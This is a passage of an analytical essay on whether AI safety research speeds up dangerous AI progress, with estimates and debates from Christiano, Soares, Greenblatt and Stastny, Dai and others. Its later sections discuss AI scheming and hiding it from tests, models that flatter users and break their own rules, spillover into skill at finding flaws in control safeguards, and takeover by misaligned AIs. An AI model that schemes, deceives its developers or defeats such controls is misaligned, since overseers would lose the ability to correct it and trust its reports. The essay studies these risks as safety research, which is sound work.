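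A protective project usually speeds up one kind of protection, but if the danger arrives sooner, every kind has less time to develop. If ten equally important efforts each lose a month, C is about 10. Christiano used 10 as a cautious guess in an online discussion soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought C had been much lower when few people were preparing for advanced AI, and he expected it to rise as more of the world began to prepare.

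The efforts that lose time include raising money for new safety methods, developing ways to verify how other countries use their chips, and campaigning for a pause in AI development. More capable AI could make up for some of the lost time, but it would probably help a safety researcher much more than a lawmaker trying to pass a bill. C is therefore higher if protection depends mostly on institutions than if it depends mostly on research.

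### How much does safety research speed up AI?

Christiano concluded that spillover is seldom a major consideration in choosing a safety project. He multiplied three rough guesses:

- Safety researchers number between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers.
- A safety researcher who ignores spillover speeds up AI about 10% as much as someone who works on capabilities directly.
- C is 10.

The product, which is the harm as a share of the benefit, is between 1% and 10%. The number of researchers matters because safety researchers do all of the safety work but only a small part of the work that advances AI. If they make up a tenth of the field and each contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher, a year of their work speeds up AI progress by 1% of a year, or 0.12 months. With C at 10, this loses 1.2 months of protective progress, compared with a benefit of 12 months.

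By this standard, the verification project in the example has unusually large spillover. It causes a fifth of a month of dangerous progress for each month of protection, while Christiano's highest estimate for safety research is a hundredth of a month.

He thought the real harm was nearer to 1% of the benefit. His calculation assumes that only AI research brings advanced AI closer, but he believed that research accounts for less than 30% of the progress, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce. He also guessed that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid spillover, the loss would be at least two to four times as large as from shrinking every topic by 30%, partly because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

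In another exchange, Christiano estimated that adding 10% more capability researchers would speed up AI by perhaps 3%, since researchers get in one another's way and progress also requires chips. If 10% of the field worked on safety and ignored spillover, he expected their work to speed up AI by less than 1%. If advanced AI were ten years away, a 1% speedup would bring it forward by about 1.2 months.

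The main disagreement is about how much one safety researcher speeds up AI. Christiano's impression was that other people worried about safety thought a safety researcher contributes around 100% as much as a capability researcher, and ten times as much when doing good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit, with C at 10.

| Contribution to AI progress, compared with a capability researcher | If 1% of researchers work on safety | If 10% do |
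|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1% | 10% |
| Equal | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times | 100% | 1,000% |

A safety researcher with better ideas could advance capabilities more than a capability researcher. One commenter argued that people worried about safety are unusually good at picturing advanced AI and at looking for designs more interesting than a bigger network, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than the field believes, and that spending more on larger networks has worked better. He thought that when people who cared about safety did speed up AI, they did so mostly by training GPT-3, which they intended as an advance in capabilities.

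That is a good defense of ordinary safety research, but a weaker one of protective capabilities. A company that trains a better theorem prover is also deliberately making a model more capable. Christiano had more sympathy for objections to building larger models early to study their safety. Building them early causes much greater spillover, and researchers can often wait and do the same work once such models exist.

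A few very harmful projects can also account for most of the average spillover. Suppose 99 of 100 safety projects each speed up AI 5% as much as ordinary capability research of the same size, and the last one speeds it up 50 times as much as that research. The average is then 55%, and nearly all of it comes from one project. If that project is recognizable in advance, researchers should look for it and leave the other 99 alone. If it isn't, Christiano's estimate of 10% may be too low for the field.

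### Would someone else have done it anyway?

People can easily skew estimates of redundancy in their own favor. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) examines the common argument that outsiders do no harm by discussing AI capabilities in public, because researchers at AI companies have already thought about these questions more thoroughly and outsiders cannot tell them anything new.

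Cameron D. rejects this, partly because some questions are "high-surface-area", with many interlocking parts and many plausible ways to approach them. Specialists can work on such a question for years and leave a useful approach untried. One of the essay's examples is prospect theory, an account by psychologists of how people weigh gains and losses, which transformed parts of economics.

Redundancy is probably high for skills that every AI company is trying to build, such as programming, and lower for unusual ideas. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar distinction in 2022. If a mainstream researcher doesn't publish an idea, someone else will probably have it a few months or years later. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI at all, but could speed it up a lot.

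Suppose a mainstream project has a 50% chance of advancing AI by a month, and 90% of that advance is redundant. The expected harm is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 months of dangerous progress. Now suppose an unusual project has a 1% chance of advancing AI by 24 months, and only 10% of that advance is redundant. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 24 × 0.9 = 0.22 months, more than four times as much. Soares therefore urged researchers on both kinds of project to be careful about what they publish.

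### Time that more researchers cannot replace

Soares also objected to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He argued that if some alignment work has to happen in sequence, a favorable ratio is not enough, because extra people cannot make up for lost years.

He imagines a world in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Researchers can also work on these four in parallel, so if advanced AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare.

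Now suppose that a project completes all 900 person-years of divisible work, nine-tenths of the total, but brings advanced AI two years closer. Only 24 years then remain, and the other four pieces still need 25, so the project has made it impossible to finish in time.

If the project had brought advanced AI only one year closer, the work would have finished just in time. In this example, then, all the harm comes from the 13th month of acceleration. The break-even rule doesn't capture this because it uses the same C for every month.

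Uncertainty makes the threshold less sharp. Suppose the long pieces are equally likely to need any length of time between 15 and 35 years. With 26 years available, the chance of finishing them is 55%, and with 24 years it is 45%. Whether the project helps then depends on how likely the divisible work was to be finished in time without it:

| | Chance of finishing the divisible work | Chance of finishing the long pieces | Chance of finishing both |
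|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible work is far behind, no project | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| Divisible work is nearly on schedule, no project | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |
| With the project | 100% | 45% | 45% |

The project doubles the chance of success in the first situation and reduces it in the second. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that the divisible work is not what limits progress on alignment.

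He thinks that studying the behavior of existing models is easy to divide among many people, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is not. He doubts, for example, that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought. He adds that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to replace its founders' flawed concepts. Christiano disagreed with the claim that alignment depends on work that must be done in sequence while capability research does not, and saw no real evidence for it. The examples from physics and mathematics show that some ideas take a long time to develop, but not that alignment needs such ideas.

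Even Soares does not reject all alignment research with spillover. He is more positive about some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, because it makes progress on the slow part of the problem.

Fast AI researchers could weaken Soares's objection. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny suggest that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of sequential thinking would take ten months. But people would have to trust these AIs with the conceptual work that Soares expects to take longest, and current models are poor at it.

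### Should developers make AI better at philosophy?

Some alignment questions can't be settled by experiment or proof. For example, an AI that understands people far better than they understand themselves will need some idea of what counts as manipulating them. Several safety researchers want to develop skill at such questions, called conceptual reasoning, ahead of other AI capabilities. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* reports that Caspar Oesterheld and his team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, are working on it.

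Greenblatt and Stastny expect that developers will eventually have to hand over nearly all safety research and strategy to AIs. They want those AIs to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. If AIs become dangerous before they are good at conceptual reasoning, developers will have to hand over to riskier systems. Training AIs in conceptual reasoning early could avoid this. Possible methods include forecasting practice, games that require decisions under uncertainty, and large amounts of data from human experts.

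They accept that some general acceleration of AI may be unavoidable, but in most circumstances they advise against trying to make AI more useful in general, because success would clearly speed up AI progress.

Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the benefit is large partly because the work would duplicate little of what AI companies will do anyway. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve AI's performance on work that customers can check quickly, but much weaker reasons to improve its judgment on questions with little feedback. Greenblatt and Stastny still expect commercial incentives to produce a reasonable fraction of what safety needs, though not enough.

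In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of good philosophy by default. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to reason in ways that people would endorse. But he adds that getting the ability early could matter, especially for using AIs in safety research before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt and Stastny want the same benefit, so he disagrees with them mainly about priorities.

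Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes improving a related skill, strategic judgment. An AI with good strategic judgment might recognize that it is too dangerous for AIs to keep improving themselves, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy has a clearer goal and builds on simpler planning skills that are easier to train.

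A pause would give every kind of protective work more time. With the numbers from the verification example, even a 10% chance of a one-year pause would add 1.2 months on average and cancel the spillover. However, Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AIs are misaligned, because better strategic skill would also help them take over. Commenters added that plenty of people already understand the danger and still can't coordinate the world, and that strategic skill will probably improve along with general ability whether or not anyone works on it.

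### Can neglected skills be separate from AI research?

An online critic of such proposals argued that alignment research and AI research need many of the same improvements in models. Today's models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. A model without these weaknesses might also be better at inventing new network designs and choosing research directions. The critic argued only that the work poses unnecessary risks when safer projects look equally promising, not that it would do more harm than good.

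The critic also saw a contradiction in how supporters defend the work. Supporters say a small team can improve conceptual reasoning a lot because AI companies have neglected it. But when someone raises spillover, they answer that the companies have already made all the easy improvements in AI research. If the two skills overlap, these claims are hard to reconcile, because an easy improvement in one should also be an easy improvement in the other.

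A researcher who works on conceptual reasoning replied with an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. An Ainu speaker could probably make AI models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, even though AI companies have worked hard on debating in general and the two tasks overlap heavily. The models can already debate, so training only has to connect that ability to the language.

Conceptual reasoning may sometimes work the same way. While building a set of questions about decision theory, the researcher's team saw older Claude models justify a choice with statements such as "0>1", a mistake they did not seem to make elsewhere. A few examples might teach a model to apply the arithmetic it already knows to philosophy, without improving its arithmetic.

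The reply resolves the contradiction by showing how a neglected skill can overlap with a well-developed one and still be easy to improve. But it doesn't show that most conceptual reasoning is like this. If a model fails at philosophy because it can't judge an argument without an answer to check against, fixing that weakness would probably help it judge research ideas too.

Spillover also depends on the form of the work. The researcher agreed that new training techniques usually spread to other subjects, but thought that recordings of philosophers' discussions or tests of philosophical skill would spread much less. Capabilities staff at AI companies had often told the researcher that philosophy data was too far from their products to help much. The critic worried that a company might see a narrow technique succeed and apply it to other skills. That risk is much smaller with a collection of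 philosophical conversations.

They also disagreed about whether better reasoning would make it safe to hand over research. The critic thought trust was the bigger obstacle, since current models flatter users and sometimes break their own rules. The researcher answered that models are already aligned well enough for greater ability to help, and said that Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more useful for experimental alignment work than Opus 4.1. That example is stronger evidence for using AIs as assistants, whose work people can still check, than for leaving them in charge.

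### Dangerous skills that nobody else is building

The researcher was more worried about spillover into skills that would help an AI take over but that no company is trying to develop. One is finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards meant to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The researcher was less worried about spillover into AI research ability, because companies already spend so much on it that a small safety team can add little.

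Under the break-even rule, an advance in the ability to defeat safeguards could do more harm than a larger advance in AI research ability. Suppose a project advances AI research ability by 1.2 months, and 95% of that is redundant. With C at 10, the harm is 0.05 × 1.2 × 10 = 0.6 months of protective progress. If the project also advances the ability to defeat safeguards by 0.3 months, none of it redundant, that adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 months of harm, five times as much.

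williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that conceptual reasoning is itself such a skill. Supporters of the work had already called scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expected better reasoning to speed up safety more than scheming. williawa expects the reverse. On this view, current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at conceptual reasoning does much to stop them from turning that misalignment into a coherent plan. Removing the weakness would make scheming more likely before AIs became more useful in other ways, so developers would get less safe work out of them.

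This argument conflicts with the earlier critic's. williawa thinks conceptual reasoning is almost independent of general capability. If so, training it would add little to AI research ability and have little effect on timelines, and whether to train it would depend on the risk of scheming. The earlier critic thinks conceptual reasoning and general capability overlap so much that separating them is unlikely to work. In that case, better conceptual reasoning will come with general progress anyway, and holding it back separately would be difficult.

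Researchers could test part of this with the two-copy experiment outlined earlier, using conceptual reasoning as the protective skill. They would compare how well each copy does AI research, finds flaws in safeguards and resists opportunities to deceive its developers. A copy that was good at scheming might hide it, so a good result on the last test would be weaker evidence than a bad one.
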